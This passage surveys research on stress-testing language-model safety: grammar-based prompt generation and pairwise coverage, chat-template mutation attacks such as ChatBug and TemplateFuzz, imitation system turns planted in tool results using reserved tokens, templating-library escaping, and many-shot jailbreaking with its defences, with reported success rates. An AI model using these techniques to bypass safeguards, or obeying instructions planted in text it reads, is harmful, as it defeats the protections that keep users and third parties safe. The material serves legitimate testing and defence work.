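They also found that the search's results depended on which human-written primitives it could use. With the full set, the 20 best programs against GPT-4o averaged more than 80 per cent by the tenth round. They then allowed only two general primitives, one that adds text and one that runs any Python code. These can express everything the others can, but the 20 best programs still averaged less than 70 per cent after 80 rounds.

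The most effective programs for one model were rarely as effective on another, although many also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. To find out why a program works on a given model, a tester can remove one primitive at a time and run it again. However, the program records only how someone made the prompt, so describing the parts of the finished prompt requires a grammar of the prompt itself.

### A small prompt grammar

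The grammar below covers harmless cookery prompts. Empty quotation marks mean that the part is left out.

```
<prompt>  ::= <role> <context> <request> <format>
<role>    ::= "" | "You are a cookery teacher."
            | "You are a restaurant chef."
            | "You are a food writer."
<context> ::= "I have only one pan." | "I do not eat eggs."
<request> ::= "How do I make onion soup?"
            | "How do I make tomato sauce?"
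            | "How do I make flatbread?"
            | "How do I make lentil curry?"
            | "How do I make an omelette?"
<format>  ::= "" | "Answer in three sentences."
            | "Answer as a numbered list."
            | "Answer as a table."
```

No rule refers back to itself, so the number of prompts is finite: 4 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 160. One derivation looks like this:

```
<prompt>
├── <role> ───── You are a cookery teacher.
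├── <context> ── I have only one pan.
├── <request> ── How do I make onion soup?
└── <format> ─── Answer as a table.
```

If each rule's alternatives are numbered from 0, the four choices are 1, 0, 0 and 3. Anyone with the grammar can rebuild the exact prompt from those numbers. GPTFuzzer's rewrites are randomly sampled, so they can't be rebuilt this way. The model under test may still answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

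A subtree swap exchanges matching branches of two prompts. Take a second prompt with the choices 0, 1, 3 and 2: "I do not eat eggs. How do I make lentil curry? Answer as a numbered list." Swapping the `<format>` branches gives 1, 0, 0, 2 and 0, 1, 3, 3. The first prompt now asks for a list and the second for a table, and nothing else has changed. Suppose the model repeatedly ignored the first prompt's one-pan restriction before the swap. If it follows the restriction afterwards, the table instruction probably contributed to the failure. If it still doesn't, the tester can swap another branch.

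A tester can also delete part of a rule. Without `<request>`, the first rule generates 32 prompts such as "You are a cookery teacher. I have only one pan. Answer as a table." The original grammar can't produce any of them, and a sensible reply would ask what the user wants to cook. Deleting a single alternative leaves only well-formed prompts. Without the table instruction, 120 remain, and a failure that occurs with the full grammar but never among these 120 must involve that instruction.

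For a safety test, the tester would already know whether the model should answer or decline each of the five requests. Varying the other parts would then show whether role, context or format affects the model's decision.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

Testing all 160 prompts would be feasible, but the number grows quickly with every new part. Software testers often use pairwise coverage instead, which requires any two values from different parts to occur together in at least one test. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four software settings and 34 valid combinations, where nine tests cover every valid pair.

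The cookery grammar has 82 pairs. Twenty of them combine a role with a request, and each prompt contains only one such pair, so covering them all takes at least 20 prompts. Twenty are enough, as this table shows. Each cell is one prompt, "pan" means the user has only one pan, and "eggs" means the user doesn't eat eggs.

| Request | No role | Teacher | Chef | Food writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion soup | no format, pan | sentences, pan | list, eggs | table, eggs |
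| Tomato sauce | sentences, eggs | list, eggs | table, pan | no format, pan |
| Flatbread | list, pan | table, pan | no format, eggs | sentences, eggs |
| Lentil curry | table, eggs | no format, eggs | sentences, pan | list, pan |
| Omelette | no format, pan | sentences, pan | list, eggs | table, eggs |

Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports in which pairwise tests could detect over 70 per cent of faults, and tests of every three-way combination about 90 per cent. Those figures come from ordinary software and may not hold for language models. FuzzLLM's results on GPT-4 include a three-way effect, in which the combination of role play and an output constraint was much less effective when privilege escalation was added. The 20 prompts in the table cover 76 of the cookery grammar's 192 triples. Covering all 192 takes at least 80 prompts, half the full set.

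Random variation in the model's responses increases the number of calls needed. Each pair of role and request occurs in only one cell of the table. If the model fails on one of these prompts 20 per cent of the time, a single run will probably miss the failure, and the tester needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Running every prompt 14 times takes 280 calls for the pairwise set and 2,240 for all 160 prompts.

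A coverage figure also depends on how the tester divides the prompt. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of tests that vary an image and a question together, makes this point about its own factors. If the cookery tester treated role and context as one introduction with eight possible values, pairwise coverage would need 8 × 5 = 40 prompts, which would cover every combination of role, context and request. Readers therefore need the list of parts to interpret a report of "full pairwise coverage".

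Some safety tests count coverage in a similar way. *ASTRAL* (2025) does so over categories of harm, writing styles and persuasion techniques. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* that exhaustive testing scales badly. Eight features with five values each have 390,625 combinations, which would take over 22 days to test at five seconds each.

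Their own tool describes a prompt by features of style, content and perturbation (such as spelling mistakes) and uses earlier results to choose which combinations to test next. In nearly all of 18 test configurations, this guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing. A version that also rewarded distance from earlier failures found fewer failures, but of more kinds. Guided search is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants as many failures as possible. Pairwise coverage shows which combinations the tester has tried, including those that produced no failures.

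In Sorokin and colleagues' tool, a language model writes the prompt from the chosen features. The coverage figure is therefore a count of the features the tester requested, and someone has to check that the text has them. The cookery grammar doesn't have this problem because its parts are fixed strings.

### Searching a grammar for variety

Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025), in *Diverse Prompts*, used a context-free grammar to study how a prompt's structure affects performance on ordinary tasks. They did not test safety. In simplified form, with a question mark after each optional part, their grammar is:

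```
<prompt> ::= <role>? <task> <examples>? <reasoning>? <question> <instruction>
```

The grammar has ten roles and ten reasoning requests, which ask the model to think in one to ten steps. The rule for examples is recursive, so a prompt can have any number of examples. As in the cookery grammar, a list of rule choices identifies each prompt.

Santos and colleagues searched this space with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. The features included the number of examples, the depth of reasoning and the length of the prompt. The search generated 50 prompts, scored each on 50 questions, placed them in the grid and mutated some, then repeated this for ten rounds. They ran it on seven tasks with four models of fewer than ten billion parameters.

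To measure variety, they used a grid with examples on one axis and reasoning depth on the other. MAP-Elites filled over 60 per cent of the grid with prompts scoring above 55 per cent in 21 of 28 runs, compared with six for random sampling. But six of the seven tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing on 50 questions would score above 55 per cent about a quarter of the time. Because the algorithm keeps the best score in each cell, some of the filled cells are probably due to luck.

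The seventh task, a logic puzzle, had three possible answers, so guessing is a less likely explanation. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the high-scoring prompts for this task had no examples, compared with only about a quarter of all the prompts generated for it. Santos and colleagues report correlations of only about −0.2 between score and either the number of examples or prompt length. Sorting prompts by structure made the effect much easier to see, but it didn't separate structure from length, because every example also makes the prompt longer.

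The reasoning requests made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, because the study limited answers to three tokens, which left the models no room to write out any steps.

### Including the reply in the grammar

The tools described so far use their grammars or templates only to produce prompts. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) uses a grammar to describe both sides of an exchange. It extends a fuzzer called Fandango with interaction grammars, which label each message with its sender. Fandango generates one party's messages and parses the other party's replies with the same grammar. Formal constraints express relations between messages and replies that context-free rules can't, such as a requirement that a reply repeat a name from the request. Fandango also checks the replies against these constraints, which therefore serve as the test oracle.

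In one of their five case studies, they test GPT-4.1 using 11 grammar rules and four constraints. Each prompt gives the model a persona, asks for a report on a subject made up of a verb, an adjective, a noun and a place, and specifies a sequence of characters that must not appear. Fandango then checks that the reply contains the subject and avoids the forbidden sequence. If the prompt asked for a report on "painting small boats in Norway" without the letters "qu", a reply containing the word "quiet" would fail.

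This oracle matches strings exactly, so it always gives the same verdict on the same reply, which no judge in the earlier studies could guarantee. But it doesn't check meaning. A good report on "how Norwegians paint small boats" would fail because it lacks the exact phrase, while a refusal that repeated the phrase would pass. The evaluation measures how much of the grammar the tests exercised, not how often GPT-4.1 broke a rule, so it demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about the model.

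The same tests on a file transfer server show more clearly why it helps to specify the reply. The server confirmed a command to stop encrypting data but kept encrypting it. Nothing crashed, so a crash oracle would have missed the fault. Language models can similarly agree to an instruction and then ignore it.

Fandango's coverage measure follows paths down the derivation tree. With paths of length one, every alternative in the grammar has to occur at least once. Longer paths also cover choices that follow from one another, so the measure suits deep grammars. In the flat cookery grammar, the four choices are side by side and none has more than five alternatives, so five prompts can cover every path. Those five prompts would contain at most 30 of the 82 pairs, so a tester could report complete grammar coverage and still have missed most combinations of parts.

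### Limits of the author's grammar

A fuzzer that only follows a grammar never tests inputs that the grammar leaves out. The grammar that Liggesmeyer and colleagues wrote for internet name servers omits one type of record, so their tests could not reach the code that handles it. On the file transfer server with the encryption fault, Fandango exercised 80 per cent of the program's statements in about 13.5 minutes. AFLNet, a fuzzer that mutates recorded messages, reached 70 per cent in 24 hours. But AFLNet explored more of the error-handling code, because Fandango's messages were valid by construction.

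The cookery grammar has similar gaps. It always puts the role first and the format last, contains no spelling mistakes and leaves role markers and delimiters to the surrounding software. If a model failed only when the format instruction came before the request, none of the 160 prompts would reveal the failure. A second version of the first rule, with those two parts reversed, would fill this gap and add 120 prompts (the 40 without a format instruction would not change), but the grammar's author has to think of adding it. Mutating the generated prompts at random can help find other gaps, although the tester then has less control over what changes.

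Prompts that follow the grammar can also need different kinds of answer. A good answer to "I do not eat eggs. How do I make an omelette?" would suggest a substitute for the eggs, so a tester who expected the usual recipe would count the right answer as a failure. Sorokin and colleagues exclude such combinations with constraint rules. Their rules for a car assistant, for example, remove the choice of cuisine when the user is looking for a repair shop. Excluding the egg-free omelette leaves 144 cookery prompts, and 20 of them still cover every remaining pair if the omelette row uses the one-pan context throughout.

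A constraint helps only with conflicts that the grammar's author has noticed, and the less obvious ones matter more in safety tests. A question about medicine doses needs a different answer if the context mentions an infant. A change of role or context can also make an acceptable request unacceptable, so the model should respond differently. Before counting a different response as a failure, the tester has to check that the two prompts still ask for the same thing and call for the same decision.

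## Testing the chat template

The cookery grammar left role markers and delimiters to the surrounding software. That software adds them with the chat template, the part of a model's input that most resembles a formal grammar. Messages can contain almost anything, but the rules for joining them are short and exact. In simplified form they look like this:

```
<input>  ::= <turns> <hint>
<turns>  ::= <turn> | <turn> <turns>
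<turn>   ::= <opening> <label> <message> <closing>
<hint>   ::= <opening> <model-label>
```

The label is a role marker, and the opening and closing are delimiters. The last rule produces the generation hint, which opens the model's turn and leaves the model to complete it. The markers vary between model families. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists a different format for each of five open models.

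Unlike a compiler, a language model has no parser to reject malformed input. It will continue any sequence of tokens, so its behaviour on malformed input depends on what it has learned. Safety training normally uses conversations in the developer's own format. The model could learn to decline harmful requests in general, or only when the usual markers are present, because training examples in one format are consistent with both rules.

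Models' hidden states provide some evidence that the markers matter. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states, the numbers a model computes at each token, in several families of open models. At the tokens that introduce the model's turn, a simple linear classifier could detect a clear safety signal. The signal was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. This does not prove that a model needs the markers to refuse, because proving that would require a test that changes them.

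### ChatBug

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *ChatBug* that a template is a rigid format that the model must follow but the user need not. They tested eight models in two ways, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. In the first, they removed the template or replaced it with another model's. In the second, they kept the template and wrote the first few words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone for the model to continue.

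These are the attack success rates on the four open models, with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge:

| Change to the input | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Template removed | 40% | 56% | 13% | 50% |
| Template replaced with ChatML, an OpenAI format | 38% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Reply started with a fixed phrase | 89% | 84% | 36% | 84% |

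Llama-3 answered half the requests without a template but almost none with ChatML, so its refusals seem to depend more on recognisable turns than on the exact markers from its training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over between templates, although Vicuna is a clear exception.

They also scored the answers by searching for refusal phrases. For Vicuna without its template, this gave a success rate of 91 per cent instead of 40. A phrase search counts every answer without a known refusal phrase, including nonsense, as a success, so it is a poor oracle for tests that may make the model incoherent.

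In another test, they measured how much more likely a harmful answer became when they removed the template. Over sequences of up to ten tokens, the average ratio reached about 10^10. Spread evenly over ten tokens, that is a tenfold increase per token. A few extreme cases can dominate an average of ratios, so the typical increase may have been much smaller.

Removing the chat template and rewording the prompt also reinforced each other. On Llama-2, GPTFuzzer's five best templates succeeded on 7 per cent of requests with the chat template in place. Removing the chat template alone succeeded on 13 per cent, and combining the two succeeded on 83 per cent.

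Jiang and colleagues then trained Vicuna to refuse requests in altered formats, using 60 per cent of the requests for training and the rest for testing. After 20 passes through the data, none of their attacks succeeded on more than about 6 per cent of requests. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The result supports the idea that training on a single format causes the dependence. However, the tests altered the format in the same ways as the training did, so they are weak evidence about other formats. The method was also unreliable. When the group mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, attacks on one version succeeded on up to 66 per cent of requests, and its MT-Bench score was 5.26.

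### How TemplateFuzz works

Removing a whole template shows that the format matters, but not which part of it matters. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the template into five elements and defines a mutation rule for each. For each rule, the last column of the table below gives the best template's success rate on Llama-2-7B when the fuzzer could use only that rule.

| Element | Purpose | Mutation rule | Success rate |
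|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Sets the model's task and limits | Replace it with instructions to ignore the limits | 29% |
| User and assistant messages | Hold the conversation so far | Insert an invented earlier exchange | 60% |
| Role markers | Show who wrote each message | Swap one for another or remove it | 27% |
| Delimiters | Separate the messages | Replace one with a similar string or remove it | 55% |
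| Generation hint | Marks where the reply begins | Add an agreeable opening or remove the hint | 56% |

With the default template, none of the requests succeeded. With all five rules, the best template succeeded on 96 per cent.

The role-marker and delimiter rules change the form of the input but leave the messages the same. For example, the role-marker rule might label a user's question about onion soup as a system message. The other three rules can also add persuasive text, so the 55 per cent for delimiters is the clearest evidence in the table that refusals depend on format. Like GPTFuzzer's best result, this figure is probably slightly too high, because the same requests were used to choose the template.

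The fuzzer starts from the developer's default template and works as follows:

1. Try random combinations of rules on a small set of requests, and calculate the average success rate of each rule.
2. Select a template to change, using a version of GPTFuzzer's tree search.
3. Choose the rules with a roulette wheel, on which a rule with a higher score has a larger slot.
4. Apply them at random suitable positions, with a language model writing any new content.
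5. Run the new template on the harmful requests and on general-knowledge questions.
6. Add it to the tree if its success rate is above average and accuracy hardly falls, then return to step 2.

The general-knowledge questions distinguish a model whose safety behaviour has changed from one that is broken. Shen and colleagues show Llama-3-8B repeating meaningless phrases when it has no template, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. They used 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test, 20 from each of its 57 subjects. Multiple-choice accuracy is a limited check because a model that can no longer write a coherent page might still choose the right option.

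Each rule's slot on the roulette wheel is proportional to this score:

```
score = 0.2 × success rate + 0.8 × accuracy + c × sqrt( ln t / n )
```

Here t is the current round, n is the number of times the fuzzer has used the rule, and c falls from 2 to 1 during the run. Suppose that after 100 rounds the fuzzer has used two rules 20 times each, and both have an accuracy of 0.5 but their success rates are 0.6 and 0.3. When c is 1, they score about 1.00 and 0.94, so the wheel picks the first only 6 per cent more often, although it succeeds twice as often. With these settings the choice of rule is close to random, and much of the benefit of guidance probably comes from choosing which template to change.

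### TemplateFuzz's results

Shen and colleagues tried 100 templates on each of 12 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They report an average accuracy loss of 1.1 points and an average success rate of 98.2 per cent, counting a request as a success if any of the five best templates worked. The best single template averaged 90.5 per cent. The 1.1-point loss matches the average for the best single template on the six smaller models, where the success rate was 94.7 per cent. For those models, one template each was enough to remove most refusals with little loss of accuracy.

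TemplateFuzz also repeated ChatBug's changes to the chat template. On Llama-3-8B, removing the template succeeded on 67 per cent of requests but lowered accuracy by 30 points, while TemplateFuzz's best template succeeded on 92 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than three points. On Qwen3-8B, removing the template succeeded on only 12.5 per cent of requests, while the two replacement templates succeeded on 38 and 57 per cent. Llama-3 showed the opposite pattern, so a tester cannot assume that the same kind of format change will have the largest effect on every model.

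GPTFuzzer's best template averaged about 69 per cent on the same 12 models. The comparison does not isolate search quality, because TemplateFuzz can change parts of the input that GPTFuzzer cannot.

Shen and colleagues' ablations, which removed or replaced parts of the tool, give a better idea of what the search contributes. The best template reached 96 per cent with the full tool, 88 without the initial sampling of rules, 83 with a genetic algorithm and 74 with random selection. Guidance therefore added about 22 points over random selection, and combining all five rules added about 35 over the best single rule. All the tests used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so different elements may matter for newer models.

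The oracle checks answers against a list of phrases. It takes less than a second to check 520 answers, while the model judge takes 24 minutes. Shen and colleagues started with refusal phrases and compared the oracle's verdicts with the model judge's. They read the answers where the two disagreed and added new patterns, including phrases typical of compliant answers, until the two agreed more than 90 per cent of the time.

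Two authors then labelled 520 answers by hand to check the result. The reported accuracy is 88 per cent for the improved list and 89 per cent for the model judge. But the judge reportedly identified 97.5 per cent of the successes and misclassified 2.5 per cent of the refusals, which would make its accuracy about 97.5 per cent whatever the mix of answers. The corresponding figures for the improved list imply an accuracy of about 92 per cent, not 88. An error rate of 8 or 12 per cent can't explain a rise from zero to 96 per cent, but it could change the order of rules that scored 55, 56 and 60.

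### Who controls the template

Someone who runs an open model can change its template, but they can also retrain the model, so a weakness in the template may add little to what they could already do. Testing the template is still useful because it shows how much safety training depends on one format, and because a developer who uses the wrong template by accident could expose the same weakness.

Template tests also show whether a safety result holds outside the default format. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions further trained to imitate another model. The further training made the models less safe with and without a chat format, but how much less depended on the format. A test in one format could therefore detect the loss but give a misleading estimate of its size.

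Someone who controls only the user's text, or a document the model reads, cannot change the template. They can imitate it in their text, but the surrounding software determines what the model receives. Some commercial services fall between these two settings. According to Jiang and colleagues, in 2024 Microsoft's Azure service let customers send GPT-3.5 a complete input, template included. Anthropic let them write the start of Claude's reply, and OpenAI's own service allowed neither. Removing the template, which required Azure's level of access, raised the success rate with GPT-3.5 from 6 to 77 per cent.

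In TemplateFuzz's tests on commercial models, the attacker controls only the text. Shen and colleagues generated templates using open models from the same families as five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and placed these templates in prompts to the commercial models. On average, at least one of the five best templates succeeded on 90 per cent of the 100 requests. The best single template averaged 63 per cent, with a range of 40 to 100 per cent. The templates could also contain new instructions and invented conversations, and the tests did not include the same content in plain words for comparison, so the results do not show how much imitating a template contributed.

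### Reserved tokens

Many open models represent each marker as a reserved token, a single vocabulary entry kept for that purpose. The same characters can also reach the model as several ordinary tokens, and the two versions look identical in a text log. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, determines which version the model receives, and whoever runs the model controls the tokenizer.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the difference between these versions. Their attacker controls the text of one tool result, such as a web page that an assistant has looked up. The text contains an imitation system turn that tells the model to use a tool of the attacker's choice, and the attack succeeds if the model calls that tool. The group compared four versions:

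- Reserved: the markers arrive as reserved tokens.
- Split: the same characters arrive as ordinary tokens.
- Matched: the markers stay reserved, but nearby ordinary words are split to give the same token count as the split version.
- Plain: the instruction uses ordinary words in place of the markers.

The matched version is needed because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens. These are the success rates on 400 cases in which the attacker's tool would do direct harm:

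| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 83% | 75% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 40% | 52% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 71% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 85% | 26% | 31% |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, but losing the reserved tokens lowered the success rate by about 60 points on three of the models, although the text was identical. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, imitating the reserved tokens with ordinary ones was less effective than using plain words. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by only 8 points because the model could recognise the imitation from its text while reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues turned off its written reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. The effect was smaller in complete multi-step tasks, at 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B.

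The group also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. None had favoured reserved markers before tuning, and all three responded more strongly to them afterwards. This is direct evidence that instruction tuning gives the markers their influence, although the experiment measured whether models followed planted instructions, not whether they refused harmful requests.

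Hugging Face, which hosts open models, provides a tokenizer option that splits reserved tokens into ordinary ones. It affects only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the markers for tool calls and tool results. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models, 255 had at least one such gap. Zhan and colleagues built imitations using only these omitted markers. The attack was weaker, but reserved tokens still added 9 to 20 points to its success rate on the four models they tested.

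An attacker can also change the spelling of the markers. On Llama-3.1, splitting reduced the attacker's best result from 98 to 53 per cent when the attacker could choose from six fixed respellings. A search through more than 100 alternatives raised it again to 92 per cent. Splitting therefore blocks the standard imitation but protects much less against an attacker who adapts.

### Escaping in templating libraries

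Applications often use a templating library to insert a document or a user's message into a longer prompt. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) studied one such library, Handlebars, which web developers also use. By default, Handlebars escapes inserted text, replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML. It can also insert the text unchanged.

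HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. It therefore alters every marker in the ChatML and Llama-3 formats, but none in formats that use Markdown headings or a name followed by a colon. It leaves two of the six Llama-2 markers intact.

Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four commercial models, with the attacker controlling one inserted field. When the planted instruction told GPT-4o mini to abandon its task, escaping reduced the success rate of Llama-3-style markers from 56 to 12 per cent. Colon-based markers succeeded every time, with or without escaping. However, the same instruction with no markers succeeded 88 per cent of the time, so an attacker had little reason to use Llama-3-style markers. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every version, and the choice of model affected the results much more than escaping did.

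Rashidi tested each combination of model, format and escaping on only 16 scenarios, three times each, so small differences are unreliable. Rashidi also sent each prompt as one user message, so the markers arrived as ordinary text. Escaping might help more in a system that turns the markers into reserved tokens, as Rashidi expects and the results of Zhan and colleagues suggest.

### What a tester should verify

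A harmless test could use a recipe page with an imitation system turn that asks the model to end its answer with the word "basil". The tester can then make these checks:

- Record the tokens as well as the text, and check whether any marker on the page reached the model as a reserved token. Include the markers for tools, because the splitting option skips undeclared ones without an error message.
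- Convert the tokens back into text and compare it with the original, including accents and emoji. Zhan and colleagues describe a shortcut that handled marker strings correctly but deleted emoji.
- Check the escaping against the markers of the model in use, since protection against HTML may leave them intact.
- Compare the reserved, split, matched and plain versions. If "basil" appears just as often with the plain version, the markers add nothing.
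- Repeat each test. Even with random sampling turned off, between 1 and 24 per cent of individual outcomes changed between identical runs in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

The measure also shouldn't start so close to its limit that it can hide an effect. Deng and colleagues (2026) reported that splitting the markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B, because the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this small change on their own cases, but when they counted completed attacks instead, the same way of splitting the markers lowered the success rate by 54 points.

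## First measurements of safety in long inputs, 2023 to mid-2025

The fuzzers and template tests described so far mostly changed the wording or layout of short prompts. Length became a public concern in February 2023, when Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early testers. Within about a week, users and news outlets reported moody and erratic replies.

*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Microsoft thought one cause was that very long sessions confused the model. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* described this as the model forgetting what it had been trying to answer.

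*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported on 17 February that the company was considering a limit on chat length. Microsoft then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft later gave the session limit as six turns and said it intended to raise the limit.

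The five-turn cap shows that Microsoft thought length mattered, but it doesn't show at what length behaviour changed, because five turns is only a third of the length at which the company had described problems. Some testers were also trying to provoke the chatbot, so its odd replies may have been caused as much by what they wrote as by the length of the conversations.

### Many examples in one prompt

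In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure one effect of longer inputs. They filled a prompt with invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant complies with requests it should decline, and put the real request at the end.

A harmless version could use the cookery service that tells its assistant to answer in French. The tester writes a prompt with many invented exchanges in which the assistant answers in English, adds a real question about soup, and records how many exchanges it takes before the assistant answers that question in English.

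On the tasks in their main test, Anil and colleagues found that the method never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. They saw the effect in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. They also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular unsafe reply, which followed a power law. In its simplest form:

```
−log P(n) = C × n^(−α)
```

P(n) is the probability of the reply after n examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. If C is 8 and α is 0.3 for a short reply, its probability is 0.03 per cent after one example, 0.7 per cent after five, 22 per cent after 256 and 37 per cent after 1,000. A tester who stopped at five examples would probably see only safe answers, even though the unsafe reply would already be about 20 times as likely as after one example.

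This makes the probability useful as an early warning. But it covers only one exact reply, and a model can word an unsafe answer in many other ways, so it can't be read as an attack success rate.

The curve has the same form as the one Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, but here n is the number of examples in a single prompt, and the model reads all of them before it answers.

Anil and colleagues attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, the company's summary of the research, reports that performance on harmless tasks improved with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law. This fits the explanation well,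 though two curves of the same shape can have different causes.

If the explanation is right, developers can't simply remove the weakness, because users benefit from the same ability. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that models did much better on a wide variety of ordinary tasks when given hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few.

Larger context windows make room for more examples. According to *Many Shot Jailbreaking* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. At 150 tokens per example, a window of 4,096 tokens holds 27 examples, and one of 10 million holds more than 66,000. Llama 2 70B had a 4,096-token window, which limited how many examples Anil and colleagues could test it with.

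The power law also shows why a defence can look better than it is. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

```
log(−log P) = log C − α log n
```

C sets the height of the line and α its slope. Anil and colleagues found that training models to resist these prompts raised the line but left the slope unchanged. In the example above, doubling C would require an attacker to use about ten times as many examples, since 2^(1/0.3) is roughly 10. That is a real obstacle if the context window is fixed, but windows had just grown by a factor of 2,500. Schaeffer, a co-author, reports that changing the prompt before the model received it worked better than training, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

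### Repeating the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested two defences. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper, so the replication was not fully independent.

One defence removes the model's real role markers from the user's text, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. The other trains the model further on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and half of these used invented markers. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve the model's conversational ability and in-context learning.

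They tested 100 prompts from each of four sets. In three sets, the examples showed an assistant answering harmful questions, and in the fourth they showed it insulting the user. The training used other items from the first harmful set and from the insult set. This table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judges, rated inappropriate. A full prompt had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set.

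| Test set | No examples | 4 examples | Full prompt | Full prompt, markers removed | Full prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% | 73% | 0% |

The training also helped on sets 2 and 3, which it had not included. With both defences together, neither judge rated more than 3 per cent of replies inappropriate on any set. The other judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was within three points of these figures except for insults with the markers removed, where its figure was 54 per cent rather than 73. The judges may disagree about what counts as an insult.

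Ackerman and Panickssery also found that training flattened the slope, contrary to the earlier result. On three of the sets, adding examples no longer made the unsafe reply more likely. They attribute the difference to the invented markers in their training data. They also suspect that removing the real markers worked so well partly because a small model has trouble following invented ones. If so, removing them would protect a more capable model less.

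On the first set, the slope remained but was about half as steep as it was with the markers removed and no training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start to give unsafe answers on this set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. However, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists a window of 128,000 tokens for the same model. If that is correct, 256 examples would fit, and the defence still needs to be tested at that length.

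The training had few measurable drawbacks. The model did as well as before on a task it could solve only by learning from examples, and it declined fewer harmless requests. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in ordinary conversation, though, it rated the original model's better 53 per cent of the time and the trained model's better 22 per cent.

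### A training set called LongSafety

Two groups studied safety when a user gives a model a long document and asks questions about it, which is much more common than filling a prompt with invented exchanges. Both groups named their work LongSafety.

*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training set of 17,000 samples with an average length of 40,900 tokens, and LongSafetyBench, a separate test set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions of similar length. The samples cover harmless documents with a harmful or misleading question, documents with some harmful passages, and documents that are harmful throughout.

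Each test question typically offers four responses. One misunderstands the task, another misses the relevant information, a third recognises the danger but responds unsafely, and the last is safe. The safety score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the safe response. Training raised this score by 3 to 15 points for all six open models that Huang and colleagues tried. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43 to 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B from 51 to 67.

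They conclude that a model can't become safe on long inputs just by combining short safety examples with general long-context training. To check this, they removed the documents from their training set and kept the same questions and answers. The first row of this table shows the original models. The training for all the other versions also included general long-context data:

| Safety data in the training mix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
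|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43% | 51% |
| HH-RLHF, a general short set | 45% | 52% |
| BeaverTails, another general short set | 46% | 51% |
| LongSafety without the documents | 50% | 59% |
| LongSafety with the documents | 55% | 64% |

On both models, the version without the documents achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain. Roughly half to two-thirds of the advantage over the general safety sets therefore came from training on more suitable questions, and the rest from training on long inputs.

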